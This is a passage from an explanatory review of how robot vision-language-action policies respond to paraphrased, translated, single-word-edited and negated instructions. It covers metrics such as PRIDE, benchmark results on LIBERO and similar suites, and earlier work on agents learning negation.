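Success falls further as the request becomes less direct. Averaged over all object wordings, it was 82.7% when the action wording stayed the same. This is lower than the 95.0% for unchanged instructions because the average includes renamed objects. Success was between 65% and 70% with an added adverb or a synonym for the verb, and between 57% and 64% with restructured commands, statements of need and polite requests. It was 48.1% with questions that only imply the request and 48.4% with hints. The lowest rate was 30.4%, for a hint combined with an everyday synonym for the object.

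A keyword-triggered policy would have trouble with a hint such as "The stove is still off". The hint doesn't contain "turn", and "stove" occurs in three of the ten instructions: turning on the stove, putting the bowl on it, and pushing the plate to the front of it. A polite question such as "Could you turn on the stove?" keeps both words, and policies handled polite questions much better than hints (64.2%).

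But a policy that used the whole sentence could also fail on indirect requests. "Is the stove heating up?" might be a request for information, and the human judges agreed least about indirect forms. The fall to 48% is therefore weaker evidence about whether the policy uses meaning than the smaller loss from "cooker", which leaves no doubt about what the speaker wants.

### PRIDE: more credit for harder paraphrases

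A success rate counts success on "carefully turn on the stove" the same as success on "Is the range hot yet?", although the second is much further from the training sentence. Kim and colleagues therefore devised PRIDE, a score that weights each success by the distance between the paraphrase and the original instruction.

1. Keyword similarity compares the content words of the original, o₁ to oₙ, with those of the paraphrase, p₁ to pₘ. A language model turns each word into a vector e, and each original word is paired with its closest counterpart: S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ)).
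2. Sentence-tree similarity compares grammar. A parser links every word to the word it depends on, which gives one tree per sentence, T_O and T_P. The labels are parts of speech and grammatical relations, so swapping one noun for another should change nothing. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other: S_T = 1 − TED / (|T_O| + |T_P|), where |T| is the number of nodes.
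3. Paraphrase distance combines the two: PD = 1 − (αS_K + (1 − α)S_T), with α = 0.5 unless stated otherwise.
4. A successful trial earns PD, and a failed one earns 0.

In this example with invented numbers, "Could you turn on the cooktop?" is a paraphrase of "turn on the stove". "Turn" appears in both, so its similarity is 1. If "stove" and "cooktop" have a similarity of 0.7, S_K is (1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.85. The trees have four and six nodes, and inserting "could" and "you" takes two edits, so S_T is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The distance is 1 − (0.85 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.175. A robot that turned on the stove would score 0.175 for this trial.

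Kim and colleagues report PRIDE as a percentage, for which this formula needs one more step. The average distance for each type lies between 0.03 and 0.42, so a plain average of the earned distances could never reach the 65.4% they give for π0.5. The percentages make sense as the distance earned divided by the distance available:

PRIDE (%) = 100 × Σ(PD of successful trials) / Σ(PD of all trials)

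Suppose a policy is tested on three paraphrases with distances of 0.05, 0.175 and 0.4 and fails only the last. Its success rate is 67%, but its PRIDE score is 0.225 / 0.625, or 36%.

On the real data, PRIDE lowers π0.5's score from 71.4% to 65.4% and VLA-Adapter's from 46.3% to 36.1%. VLA-Adapter's successes are therefore more concentrated on easy paraphrases than π0.5's. The ranking of the seven configurations stays the same. Raising α, which gives more weight to changed words and less to changed grammar, lowers every configuration's score. The drop is steepest for the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which is consistent with their large losses when objects have new names.

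The distances are rough for individual sentences. "Turn on the range" differs from the original by one noun, yet Kim and colleagues list a grammatical distance of 0.38 for it, compared with an average of 0.05 for everyday object synonyms. The parser probably analysed "on" differently in the two sentences. PRIDE also relies on the two sentences having the same meaning. "Do not turn on the stove" keeps both content words and would have a distance of only about 0.1, so the score can't be used to detect changes in meaning.

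### Where the arm went in failed trials

Kim and colleagues compared failed trials with successful ones to find out whether paraphrases disturbed the choice of task or the movement itself. For each task, they reduced the gripper's path in every successful trial to 50 points and averaged these paths into a reference. They then measured each trial's distance from the reference using dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two paths in order while allowing for differences in speed. They used the largest distance among the successful trials as the cut-off.

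They counted a failure inside the cut-off as an execution error, meaning that the arm attempted the right task but failed to complete it, and a failure outside it as a planning error. Depending on the configuration, between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were planning errors. Stricter cut-offs increased this share.

Paraphrasing added few failures close to the usual path. In nearly all the additional failures the robot left that path, which rules out clumsiness as the main cause. In the six configurations with a fine-tuned backbone, failures inside the cut-off made up 1.6% to 5.2% of all paraphrased trials. With the original wording, the same six failed in 1.2% to 3.9% of trials.

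A path outside the cut-off does not by itself show that the arm was performing another task, because Kim and colleagues measured distance only from the right task's path, not from the paths of the other nine. An arm that hovers in mid-air or heads for a point between two objects also ends up outside the cut-off. So might an arm that goes to the right object, misses the grasp and then fumbles, because the comparison covers the path up to the length of the longest successful trial. An arm performing the wrong task could also fall within the cut-off. Three LIBERO-Goal tasks involve picking up the bowl and putting it somewhere, and an arm that takes it to the wrong place still follows the first half of the correct path.

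*CoBoVLA* provides better evidence, since some of the same paraphrases caused clean switches from one trained task to another. Checking after every step whether any of the ten goals had been met, as Jang and colleagues did, could show whether the seven configurations here also switch tasks.

### The same instruction in another language

Translating an instruction keeps its meaning but replaces almost every word the policy saw in training. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated the LIBERO instructions into Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, and ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on all four suites.

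The team used Google Translate and had people check the translations. As a second check, the team translated the sentences back into English and gave them to the policies. The predictions matched those for the original English in 98% to 99% of cases. Small changes of wording can disrupt these policies, so the sentences must have come back almost unchanged.

Averaged over the four suites, success fell from about 97% in English to between 51% and 65%, depending on the language and the policy. These averages overstate how capable the policies are in other languages. *Beyond English* (2026), a second multilingual study, also ran π0.5 with no instruction. The table compares that result with the scores Dong and colleagues measured for π0.5.

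| LIBERO suite | English | Nine other languages | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 67.8–80.8% | 64.5% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 67.8–75.4% | 66.0% |
| Long | 93.4% | 70.8–77.6% | 70.0% |
| Goal | 97.6% | 11.4–16.8% | 9.0% |

In most languages, the policy succeeds only a few percentage points more often with the translated instruction than with no instruction, so most of its remaining success comes from the scene alone. French does slightly better than most, but even French reaches only 13.6% on LIBERO-Goal. OpenVLA-OFT's scores on that suite are similarly low, from 6.4% in Arabic to 15.2% in French.

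Dong and colleagues sampled 100 failed trials and noted the first movement in each that went irrecoverably wrong. It was the movement towards the target in 53 trials and the grasp in 18. This suggests that the arm often set off for the wrong place, although the counts are not broken down by suite.

Failing on Thai instructions is weak evidence that a policy relies on keywords in English, because a person who reads only English would also fail in Thai yet understand every English paraphrase. Success in Thai would have been more informative, because no English keyword learned in training could have caused it. The experiment does show that, after ordinary fine-tuning, any knowledge of other languages in the backbone rarely affects the robot's movements.

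One of two repairs that helped was fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on the Chinese instructions, which raised its success on LIBERO-Goal from 9.8% to 76.4%. The policy can therefore learn to follow Chinese instructions when they are paired with demonstrations, but this does not show that it would follow Chinese wordings that were not in its training data.

The other repair needs no training. Dong and colleagues stored the policy's internal activations from English demonstrations. While the policy followed a translated instruction, they shifted its activations towards the most similar stored ones at the steps where language affects the action most. For π0.5, average success rose to between 80% and 82%. For the average to be that high, success on LIBERO-Goal must have reached at least about 30%, even if the other three suites recovered completely. If the stored activations covered all the tasks in a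 suite, the policy may therefore still encode some information about the right task when the instruction is translated.

### Tests on physical robots

Google DeepMind has tested rewording on real robot arms since its first report on the subject, *Gemini Robotics* (2025). A two-armed ALOHA 2 robot had to pack items in a scene with a lunch bag. For each of four tasks, the team introduced typing errors into the instruction, translated it into Spanish, rephrased it, or added descriptive detail. They ran the competing policies back to back in random order so that wear or a change of light would affect them equally.

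Gemini Robotics did better than the two baselines, one of which was the team's own reimplementation of π0. With instructions in a new language, the baselines failed almost completely, while Gemini Robotics still had some success. The team suspects that the model's larger backbone and more varied training data made the difference, but did not test the two separately.

Some of the changes go beyond rewording. One instruction refers to the right compartment of a grey box, and the rephrased version changes this to "the largest container". Both phrases refer to the same place in that scene, but the robot has to compare the compartments' sizes to follow the second. The policy could therefore interpret the sentence correctly and still fail by misjudging sizes.

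*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) repeats the exercise with a newer model, again on real robots. Its main measure is a progress score from 0 to 1, which gives partial credit for an unfinished task. Google DeepMind's product page reports an average of 0.83 on familiar tasks and instructions and 0.76 with changed instructions. That is a much smaller loss than in *LIBERO-Para*, but the two tests differ in nearly every way. DeepMind's model learned thousands of tasks and was not fine-tuned on ten fixed sentences. A robot can also earn partial credit before it goes wrong, so a failure lowers the score less. The 0.76 combines results for typing errors, paraphrases, other languages and different levels of detail, so small losses on most of these could hide a severe loss on one.

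A later report, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), includes real-world trials of eight versions of a related policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The instructions include rephrasings, Spanish, and typing errors such as "the brwn bar". Two of the tasks involve grapes of different colours and different compartments of the same box, so the policy has to use the instruction to tell which grapes go where. The team used these trials to check whether a video model could predict each policy's performance, and the report gives one combined success rate per policy.

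## When one word changes the outcome

Changing a single word can change a policy's success rate far more than the averages in *LIBERO-Para* suggest. Watts and Cui compared instructions that differ by one edit. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate".

### Finding the pairs

Watts and Cui tested two policies. The first, π0.5, was fine-tuned on LIBERO's four standard suites but not on the other 90 LIBERO tasks. The second, a π0 model from the INT-ACT team, had already been trained on varied wording, so its results show how much sensitivity to wording remains after such training. Watts and Cui ran π0 on SimplerEnv's four Bridge tasks and on 16 more that they built from the benchmark's parts.

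The team first generated many rephrasings of each task and scored them in simulation. A language model then proposed sets of phrases that differ by one edit. For each of these phrases, the team ran π0 three times in each of 24 layouts, for a total of 72 runs, and ran π0.5 once in each of 50 layouts. The team compared phrases on the same layouts and random seeds, which reduced the effect of chance.

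A pair counted as a swing if its success rates, p₁ and p₂, differed significantly in a two-proportion z test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

n is the number of trials per phrase, and p̄ is the average of the two rates. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 50 trials per phrase and rates near 50%, the rates must differ by about 20 percentage points to reach that level. For π0.5, the team also required a difference of at least 18 points.

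They did not correct for the number of tests. At the 5% level, the 426 pairs they tried on π0.5 would produce about 21 swings by chance even if wording never mattered. A strict correction would divide the 5% by 426 and require a z of about 3.85. The stove pair easily passes, with a z of 9.8. A 20-point gap over 50 trials can't pass, whatever the two rates are, so the smaller swings on π0.5 need follow-up before they can be treated as established effects.

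### Synonyms, colours and a capital letter

These are some of the swings:

| Policy | Better wording | Worse wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "stove" | "hot plate" | 98 |
| π0.5 | "plate" | "dish" | 56 |
| π0.5 | "bowl" | "black bowl" | 20 |
| π0 | "purple eggplant" (onto a sponge) | "eggplant" | 61 |
| π0 | "eggplant" (another task) | "purple eggplant" | 30 |
| π0 | "pepsi" | "Pepsi" | 44 |
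| π0 | "black keyboard" | "keyboard" | 42 |
| π0 | "pepsi" | "soda" | 39 |
| π0 | "plate" | "yellow plate" | 22 |
| π0 | "plate" | "dish" | 19 |

The effect of a colour word depends on the noun. On the Bridge tasks, adding a colour tended to help when the noun was missing from the training instructions, as with "keyboard", and to hurt when the noun was familiar, as with "plate". On LIBERO, it only lowered success. "Purple" helped with the eggplant in one task and hurt in another, so no fixed rule about that word could work for both tasks.

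General words such as "can", "drink" and "thing" led to worse results than an object's everyday name, even when that name, such as "pepsi", never appeared in the training data. A policy that recognised only its trained nouns would not be expected to do better with "pepsi" than with "soda", so some of the backbone's knowledge of words probably affects how the arm moves.

The swing caused by a capital letter is the hardest to justify, because "Pepsi" and "pepsi" mean the same thing. They produce different tokens, however, so the policy receives different inputs. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in the original OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial. Typing errors and odd capitals lowered its success by 28.8 points, although some of those instructions also had a word or two changed. Synonyms lowered it by 14.8 points, and restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0.

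### Is a "hot plate" the stove?

A change in success rate between two wordings counts against a policy only if both wordings mean the same thing. "Hot plate" is questionable because it usually means a small portable cooker, and a kitchen scene may also contain an ordinary plate. But in a kitchen like LIBERO-Goal's, only one object can be switched on, so a person would have little doubt about "switch on the hot plate". The phrase is less clear as a destination, because "put the bowl on the hot plate" could refer to a heated dinner plate. π0.5's 0% success rate with "hot plate" as a destination is therefore weaker evidence against the policy.

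"Plate" also appeared in π0.5's training data, so a policy triggered by keywords might respond to it by going for the wrong object. The success rates can't confirm this because they don't record where the arm went.

Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, recorded where the arm went. They gave GR00T N1.7 two LIBERO-Spatial tasks set in the same scene. One task is to pick up the black bowl on the stove, and the other is to pick up the black bowl on the wooden cabinet. They replaced only the word for the stove or the cabinet, using five synonyms for each that did not appear in the training instructions.

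| Word used for the landmark | Gripper came within 10 cm of the right bowl | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| "stove" | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Synonyms of "stove" | 237 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Made-up words instead of "stove" | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| "wooden cabinet" | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Synonyms of "wooden cabinet" | 223 of 250 | 169 of 250 |
| Made-up words instead of "wooden cabinet" | 4 of 150 | 2 of 150 |

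The arm went to the right bowl with the synonyms but not with made-up words, so GR00T must have used something about what the synonyms mean. But with one synonym, "hotplate" (written as one word), GR00T completed the task in only 31 of 50 trials, compared with 49 of 50 with "stove".

Ambiguity is a poor explanation for these losses. If "dresser" or "sideboard" had left open which bowl was meant, the arm should sometimes have gone to the bowl on the stove. In the 81 failed trials with synonyms for the cabinet, it never did. It approached the correct bowl in 54 and neither bowl in 27. Kurihara and Sunamoto also asked the full vision-language model that GR00T's backbone comes from which bowl each instruction meant. It was right in 199 of 200 cases, although 50 of those could be answered without knowing the synonym.

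A new word can therefore disrupt the rest of a task without changing which object the policy chooses. This makes π0.5's change in success rate on the stove task harder to interpret, because even at 2% success, the arm could have set off in the right direction in many of the failed trials. However, this evidence comes from only one policy and two tasks, and the word in those tasks specifies where a bowl is, not which device to operate.

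### Could "bottle" mean two things?

Many LIBERO scenes contain several objects, and a general word such as "bottle" or "stand" can fit more than one of them. Watts and Cui reviewed the 23 sets of phrases that produced significant differences in π0.5's success rate and removed eight in which the ambiguous wording did worse. They kept sets in which it did better, since ambiguity can't explain a higher success rate. They removed no sets for π0, whose scenes contain fewer objects.

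This was a manual judgement, and other researchers judge differently. "Dish" stayed in, although Kim and colleagues had banned it from *LIBERO-Para* because it could mean the plate or the bowl. If both were on the table, part of the 56-point loss on π0.5 may come from real ambiguity. The 19-point loss on π0 is harder to attribute to ambiguity.

The reader who rejected about a third of the paraphrases by Li and colleagues used a stricter criterion. A paraphrase passed only if a robot that did exactly what the original instruction asks would also have done exactly what the paraphrase asks. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 lost 7.2 points with all paraphrases and 7.1 with the approved ones. But the original OpenVLA lost 55.8 points with the rejected paraphrases and 31.8 with the approved ones. Faulty paraphrases can therefore inflate a measured loss considerably, though OpenVLA's loss was still large without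 them.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

Watts and Cui found a significant swing in 44% of the pairs they tried on tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, too many to attribute to chance. On the other LIBERO tasks, 5% of pairs showed one, which is about what chance alone would produce, so there is little sign that single edits mattered on the unfamiliar tasks. Convoluted wording had likewise caused a 50-point loss on the fine-tuned tasks only.

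The language model chose the pairs after seeing how earlier phrases had scored, so the 44% does not estimate how often an arbitrary edit would change the outcome. The difference between the two groups is more informative than either number alone.

Watts and Cui suggest two possible explanations. The policy may have memorised a particular sentence for each task during fine-tuning, so changing a word can break the link between them. It may also pay little attention to language outside the fine-tuning data, so changing a word there would have little effect. Both could be true, and together they would produce this asymmetry.

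An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the explanation that policies memorise the phrasing of their training instructions. They trained the original OpenVLA further on LIBERO-Spatial, keeping the demonstrations but drawing each instruction from 210 phrasings of the ten tasks. A control received the same amount of extra training with the original sentences. Paraphrases lowered the success rate by 38 points before the extra training and by 32 points in the control. They did not lower it in the policy trained on varied wording, even when the phrasings had been held back from training. That policy still failed almost every trial when given another task's instruction, so it had not become robust by ignoring language.

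Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined what π0.5 does when an altered instruction or scene calls for something new. They compared 381 trials with the behaviours in the training data. In 69%, the arm carried out a familiar behaviour: the original task, another trained task, or a mixture. In one example, the robot was told to put a plate on the cabinet and put the bowl there instead. The movement became incoherent in only 4% of trials. One person labelled all the trials, and a second person who labelled 117 of them mostly agreed. These tests usually changed the goal and not just the wording, but they suggest how one word could change the outcome, because if an instruction selects among stored behaviours, a small change in wording may select the wrong one.

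The memory can't be limited to exact sentences, because GR00T found the right bowl when given words that never appeared in its training instructions. Both results would be consistent with stored behaviours that respond to similar wording.

Inattention has less direct support, and one pair of instructions is evidence against it. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials with "fire up the stove" but only 6% with "turn on the stove". "Turn on the stove" is a canonical instruction in LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 averages about 97%. A 6% success rate on one of the ten tasks would keep that average below 91%, so the pair probably comes from a different kitchen. Perhaps the trained phrase triggers a movement that suits LIBERO-Goal's layout but misses the stove elsewhere. If so, wording can matter a great deal outside the scenes where the policy learned it. Giving the policy a wrong instruction on the unfamiliar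 tasks would test inattention more directly than rewording the right one.

### Searching for the best phrase

If some wordings do much worse than the canonical instruction, others may do better. Let S(ℓ) be a policy's success rate on a task with instruction ℓ, and let ℓ₀ be the canonical instruction. Watts and Cui define the task's headroom as

max S(ℓ) − S(ℓ₀)

where the maximum is over all rephrasings that keep the goal. They estimated it with a search. A vision-language model wrote 16 rephrasings, the simulator scored them, and the model wrote 16 more with all the scores in view. After three rounds, the team took the best phrase and measured it again, 12 times in each of 24 layouts. Six of those layouts had played no part in the search, and the advantage was just as large there, so the winners were not merely lucky.

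π0 was tested on twelve Bridge tasks with different phrasings of the instructions. In five tasks, every noun in the canonical instruction also occurs in the Bridge training language. In the other seven, at least one noun is new. With canonical instructions, π0's success rate was 21 percentage points lower on the tasks with new nouns. With the best phrasing for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points.

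Watts and Cui conclude that much of what looks like a failure to generalise comes from how the instruction is phrased. The policy could already perform many of the movements, but the standard instruction did not trigger them. The phrase that worked best may have happened to resemble something in the training data, and did not necessarily describe the task more clearly.

For π0.5, rewording closed much less of the gap between fine-tuned and unfamiliar tasks. The best phrases raised success from 97% to 99% on fine-tuned tasks and from 52% to 66% on unfamiliar ones. A 33-point gap remained, perhaps because some unfamiliar tasks need movements that the policy never learned. The improvement on unfamiliar tasks is evidence that the policy doesn't completely ignore its instructions, since no phrase could have helped if it did.

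### Rules for rewriting a request

The search needs many trial runs of each task, so it can't help someone who has just asked a robot to do a new task. Watts and Cui looked for patterns that carry over to other tasks.

1. They collected 5,453 scored phrases, none from the twelve tasks they had set aside for testing. For tasks the simulator could run, the score was the success rate over 36 trials. For the rest, it was the error in the predicted gripper command compared with recorded demonstrations. This substitute is rough, with a correlation of 0.54 with success.
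2. A large language model, Claude, read the scored phrases and condensed them into 10 to 20 rules. One rule keeps "plate" and forbids "dish". Another changes "onto" to "on".
3. When a request arrives, a vision-language model describes the scene, and a second model rewrites the request according to the rules. This happens once, before the arm moves, and π0 itself stays unchanged.

The rules were tested on three kinds of request. One kind came from 37 submissions by acquaintances aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. The ranges in the table cover three rewriting models.

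| Kind of request | Success without rewriting | Relative gain from the rules | Relative gain over rewriting without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted | 24.5% | 24.4–26.5% | 23.1–29.1% |
| Written by people | 23.0% | 20.3–25.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Natural, written by a model | 26.0% | 16.1–20.5% | 4.7–7.3% |

From these starting points, a relative gain of 16 to 27% means only four to seven more successes per hundred trials, and π0 still did better with the canonical instructions (36.1%). The gains are for the best of three kinds of rulebook. The rules account for essentially the whole gain on convoluted requests, but on natural ones, a model that rewrote the request without the rules achieved much of it.

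On LIBERO, a similar procedure raised π0.5's success on fine-tuned tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and had no effect on the others. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on the few requests that used those words. When the team required every rule to hold for all tasks, the resulting rulebook did not improve success, as expected from the two eggplant tasks.

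Combining several paraphrases is a less successful alternative. Li and colleagues gave the original OpenVLA three paraphrases at every step and carried out whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two. The policy succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a single paraphrase and 85.6% for the training instruction. This method can cancel errors that differ between paraphrases, but it can't correct an error that all of them produce.

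### Two wordings in one file

Arora and colleagues found an accidental rewording in LIBERO-Goal that cut SmolVLA's successes from 37 to 11 in 50 trials. It arose because a LIBERO task file contains two versions of the instruction, one in the filename and one in a language field inside the file. The training data and standard LIBERO use the filename, but some versions of the software read the field, where the instruction for one task becomes "open the middle layer of the drawer".

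CoBoVLA's successes fell less, from 46 to 28. Nobody wrote these sentences as a test, so they are a useful example of wording that varies by accident. However, not all of them are clean paraphrases, because a drawer doesn't have layers.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite mistake in *LIBERO-PRO*. The altered instructions were in the language field, but the released code read the file name, so the policy received the original sentence in both the reworded-instruction and changed-task tests. Any policy would have looked as if it handled rewording well and ignored new requests. The maintainers have acknowledged the problem. With the correct sentences, π0.5 succeeded in 94.6% of trials on reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions, compared with 96.4% on the originals, so those particular rewordings really were mild. It succeeded in 21.2% of trials on the changed tasks.

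The mistake also casts some doubt on the trials in which Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx" and the arm followed nearly the same path. If they used the same code, the policy may never have received the "xxx". The LIBERO-Object policy that Lian and colleagues trained without any instructions is more reliable evidence that a policy can infer the task from the scene alone.

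## What "not" asks of a robot, and how early agents learned it

Unlike a paraphrase, a negation should change what the robot does, but the word "not" does not determine how. A robot told "do not pick up the cup" can stay where it is, while one told "pick up anything except the cup" has to choose another object and pick it up. A researcher therefore has to work out which behaviours a negated sentence permits before judging whether a policy handled it correctly.

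### Goals and constraints

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, built a simulated benchmark of negated instructions named NegaBench. They define the valid trials for an instruction ℓ as

T_valid(ℓ) = {τ | G(τ, ℓ) = 1 and C(τ, ℓ) = 1}

where τ is the course of a trial. G is 1 if the robot completes the task, and C is 1 if it breaks none of the constraints. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", G requires food on the plate and C rules out the chips. A robot that holds still breaks no constraint, but it fails because it never completes the task.

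A bare prohibition, such as "do not pick up the cup", has no task to complete, so G is 1 for every trial and only C matters. If the gripper is empty, the robot can comply by holding still. Pushing the bowl would also comply, although nobody asked for that. But some instructions that begin with "do not" require the robot to act. For example, "do not let the ball roll off the table" requires action if the ball is already rolling.

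Negated instructions differ in what satisfies them:

| Kind | Example | What satisfies it | Is holding still enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prohibition | "do not pick up the cup" | Anything that leaves the cup where it is | Yes |
| Excluded object | "place any food except the chips on the plate" | Putting another food on the plate | No |
| Excluded property | "pick up the drink that is not red" | Picking up a drink of another colour | No |
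| Excluded destination | "pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | Picking up the tomato and keeping it out of the box | No |
| Irrelevant negation | "put the carrot on the plate, and don't touch the towel", with no towel nearby | Putting the carrot on the plate | No |
| Conditional negation | "put the bowl on the stove unless it is hot" | Checking the stove, then placing the bowl only if it is cold | Only if the stove is hot |

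Current policies don't hold still by default. Jang and colleagues found that their robots moved even when the instruction was empty. Adding the conditional prohibition "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six VLA checkpoints they tested.

Bare prohibitions also take longer to score. The software can end an exclusion trial as soon as the robot reaches the goal by a permitted route. A prohibition trial has to run until the time limit, because the robot could still break the prohibition at the last step. A short limit therefore makes a policy look more obedient by giving it less time to disobey.

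### Two ways to miss an exclusion

A policy triggered by the keyword "chips" would choose the wrong food every time. Another might ignore "except the chips" and put any food on the plate. With chips, fries and a hamburger available, a random choice would be right two times in three. Li, Sun and colleagues used a small vision-language model to rewrite instructions for π0.5, and it made the second error, turning the sentence into "place any food on the plate".

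A success rate on exclusions therefore has to be compared with chance. If two of the three foods are allowed, a policy that picks at random succeeds two thirds of the time, so that rate is no evidence of understanding. A much lower rate suggests that naming the excluded food makes the policy more likely to pick it. When the negation is irrelevant to the task, as in INT-ACT's negation category, a policy can ignore the whole phrase and still succeed every time. Failures in that category can show that the extra words disrupt a policy, but successes can't show that it understands "not".

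NegaBench also includes instructions that exclude an object by comparison and instructions that combine several exclusions. Li, Sun and colleagues treat "pick the cup but not the nearest one" as a request for the farthest cup, which is equivalent only if there are two cups. One combined instruction rules out one of two bottles and one of two plates, so only one of the four pairings is correct. Another asks for a dumbbell that is neither the red one nor the biggest one. The red dumbbell is also the biggest, so a policy that applies only one of the two exclusions can still choose correctly.

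Ordinary instructions also use negation to rule out ways of doing a task. In the 1990s, Vander Linden and Di Eugenio's *A Corpus Study of Negative Imperatives in Natural Language Instructions* examined recipes, repair manuals and similar texts. It analysed the 165 examples that both researchers had classified the same way. Of the 106 with "do not" or "don't", 61 warned against something a reader might deliberately choose to do, such as scrubbing a parquet floor. All 59 with phrases like "be careful not to" concerned accidents or oversights, such as burning the garlic. For a robot, this second kind of warning constrains how it moves.

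It can also be unclear how long a negative instruction applies. *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (2018) distinguishes a prohibition, which tries to stop the listener from doing something, from a disallowance, which states a general rule. If "do not touch the knife" is a general rule, it still applies when the next instruction is "clear the table". A benchmark that resets the scene and the instruction after every trial can't test whether a robot still follows the rule.

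### Sentences with more than one reading

"Do not put the cup on the plate" could mean that the cup should stay where it is or that it should go somewhere else. If the cup is on the table and the robot has no other task, either outcome follows the instruction. If the robot is already holding the cup, the speaker probably wants it put down elsewhere, although holding it indefinitely would also follow the instruction. In speech, stressing "cup" could also suggest that a different object belongs on the plate, but a written instruction doesn't show that stress.

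Li, Sun and colleagues resolve such cases by pairing each negated instruction with one or more affirmative ones. They pair the instruction not to put the tomato in the box with one to put it on the plate. The rewriting model's version put it on the table, which the original sentence also allows. A physical robot was told to "clear the table and put everything into the cabinet except the diamond". The paired instruction leaves the diamond on the table, although "clear the table" could imply moving it somewhere else. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by using scenes with only one permitted outcome. They can also count broken constraints separately from unfinished tasks, so that putting the tomato on the table is not mistaken for ignoring the "not".

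"Leave the cup" contains no negation, but in most scenes it permits the same behaviour as "do not touch the cup". A policy that uses meaning should treat the two alike, unlike one that just freezes when it encounters "not". The meaning also depends on the scene. "Leave the cup on the plate" means do nothing if the cup is already on the plate, but put it down there if the gripper is holding it.

Two negations can cancel out. "Do not leave the cup untouched" requires the robot to touch the cup, so holding still fails. A policy that reaches for the cup whenever it reads "cup" would also succeed, so this sentence alone is a poor test of whether a policy understands negation. But *From No to Know* (2025), a survey of negation in models that combine language with images or other inputs, points out that in many languages a second negation reinforces the first. Some English speakers also use "don't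 touch nothing" to mean "touch nothing".

### Agents that learned "not" from scratch

Before VLAs, researchers studied negation in much smaller agents, which were learned programs that chose actions in a simulated world. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, put such an agent in a 3D room. It saw the room in first person and read each instruction word by word through a small network with no language pretraining. It learned by trial and error, earning a reward when it found the right object.

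Every room in the negation experiment held two objects, for example a box and a book. The agent had to find the box when told "find a box" and the book when told "find a not box". In training, it received positive instructions for all the objects but negated ones for only some. The test used negated instructions for eight others, including a teddy and a racket, so the agent already knew these words but had never encountered them after "not".

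Hill and colleagues varied how many words appeared after "not" in training:

| Words negated in training | Success with those words | Success with new words after "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Hill and colleagues report that an agent trained on six negated words learned its training instructions perfectly, but on other instructions did worse than choosing at random between the two objects. When told to find something that was not a teddy, for instance, it was more likely to go to the teddy than to the other object. After training on 100 negated words, it was usually right.

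The difficulty was specific to negation. Agents with the same design were nearly perfect at lifting objects they had only learned to find. They could also put objects on a bed or tray in more than 90% of trials after learning only to lift those objects.

The three word sets in the table differ in content as well as size. The six words are all in the set of 40, but the set of 100 consists largely of furniture, appliances and other household objects and shares only nine words with the set of 40. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the choice of objects. Hill and colleagues also don't report how much the results varied across repeated training runs for this experiment, so it is unclear how far below chance the 40% is.

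### "Not copper" as the name of a group

Hill and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned each negated phrase as a single label for the other training objects. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) developed this explanation in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an agent that has overfitted, meaning it has adapted too closely to its training examples, treats "not copper" as a single word instead of treating "not" as a separate element.

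Suppose the training objects are copper, gold and wood. The agent could learn a rule or a set of names:

| Instruction | Learned as a rule | Learned as a name |
|---|---|---|
| "not copper" | Anything except copper | Gold or wood |
| "not gold" | Anything except gold | Copper or wood |
| "not wood" | Anything except wood | Copper or gold |
| "not iron" (new) | Anything except iron | No learned meaning |

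In a room with copper and gold, an agent told "not copper" goes to the gold whether it has learned the rule for "not" or has only memorised what to do for each name used in training. Both approaches earn the same reward in every training room, and they differ only when a new word follows "not". In a room with iron and an axe, an agent that has learned the rule responds to "not iron" by going to the axe, while one that has only memorised the training names has no learned response. If that agent still associates "iron" with going to the iron, it may go there, which would explain results below chance.

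This also suggests why a larger vocabulary helps. With n training objects, there are n(n − 1) pairings of an instruction with a permitted object, or 30 for 6 objects and 9,900 for 100. The rule stays the same size, so it may become easier to learn than the list of pairings. This is an inference from behaviour, since neither team examined how the networks represented "not".

### Stopping the training earlier

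León and colleagues tested the explanation in two simple worlds made of square tiles. As in Hill's experiments, "not copper" meant "get something different from copper". The instruction was a picture of the object followed by a negation symbol in one world, and text in the other.

Test maps with two new objects were meant to rule out agents that scored well simply by reaching objects quickly. One object gave a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1. A reliable instruction indicated the rewarded object, and a deceptive one indicated the penalised object. An agent that follows instructions should score high with the reliable instruction and low with the deceptive one, while an agent that ignores them should score the same with both.

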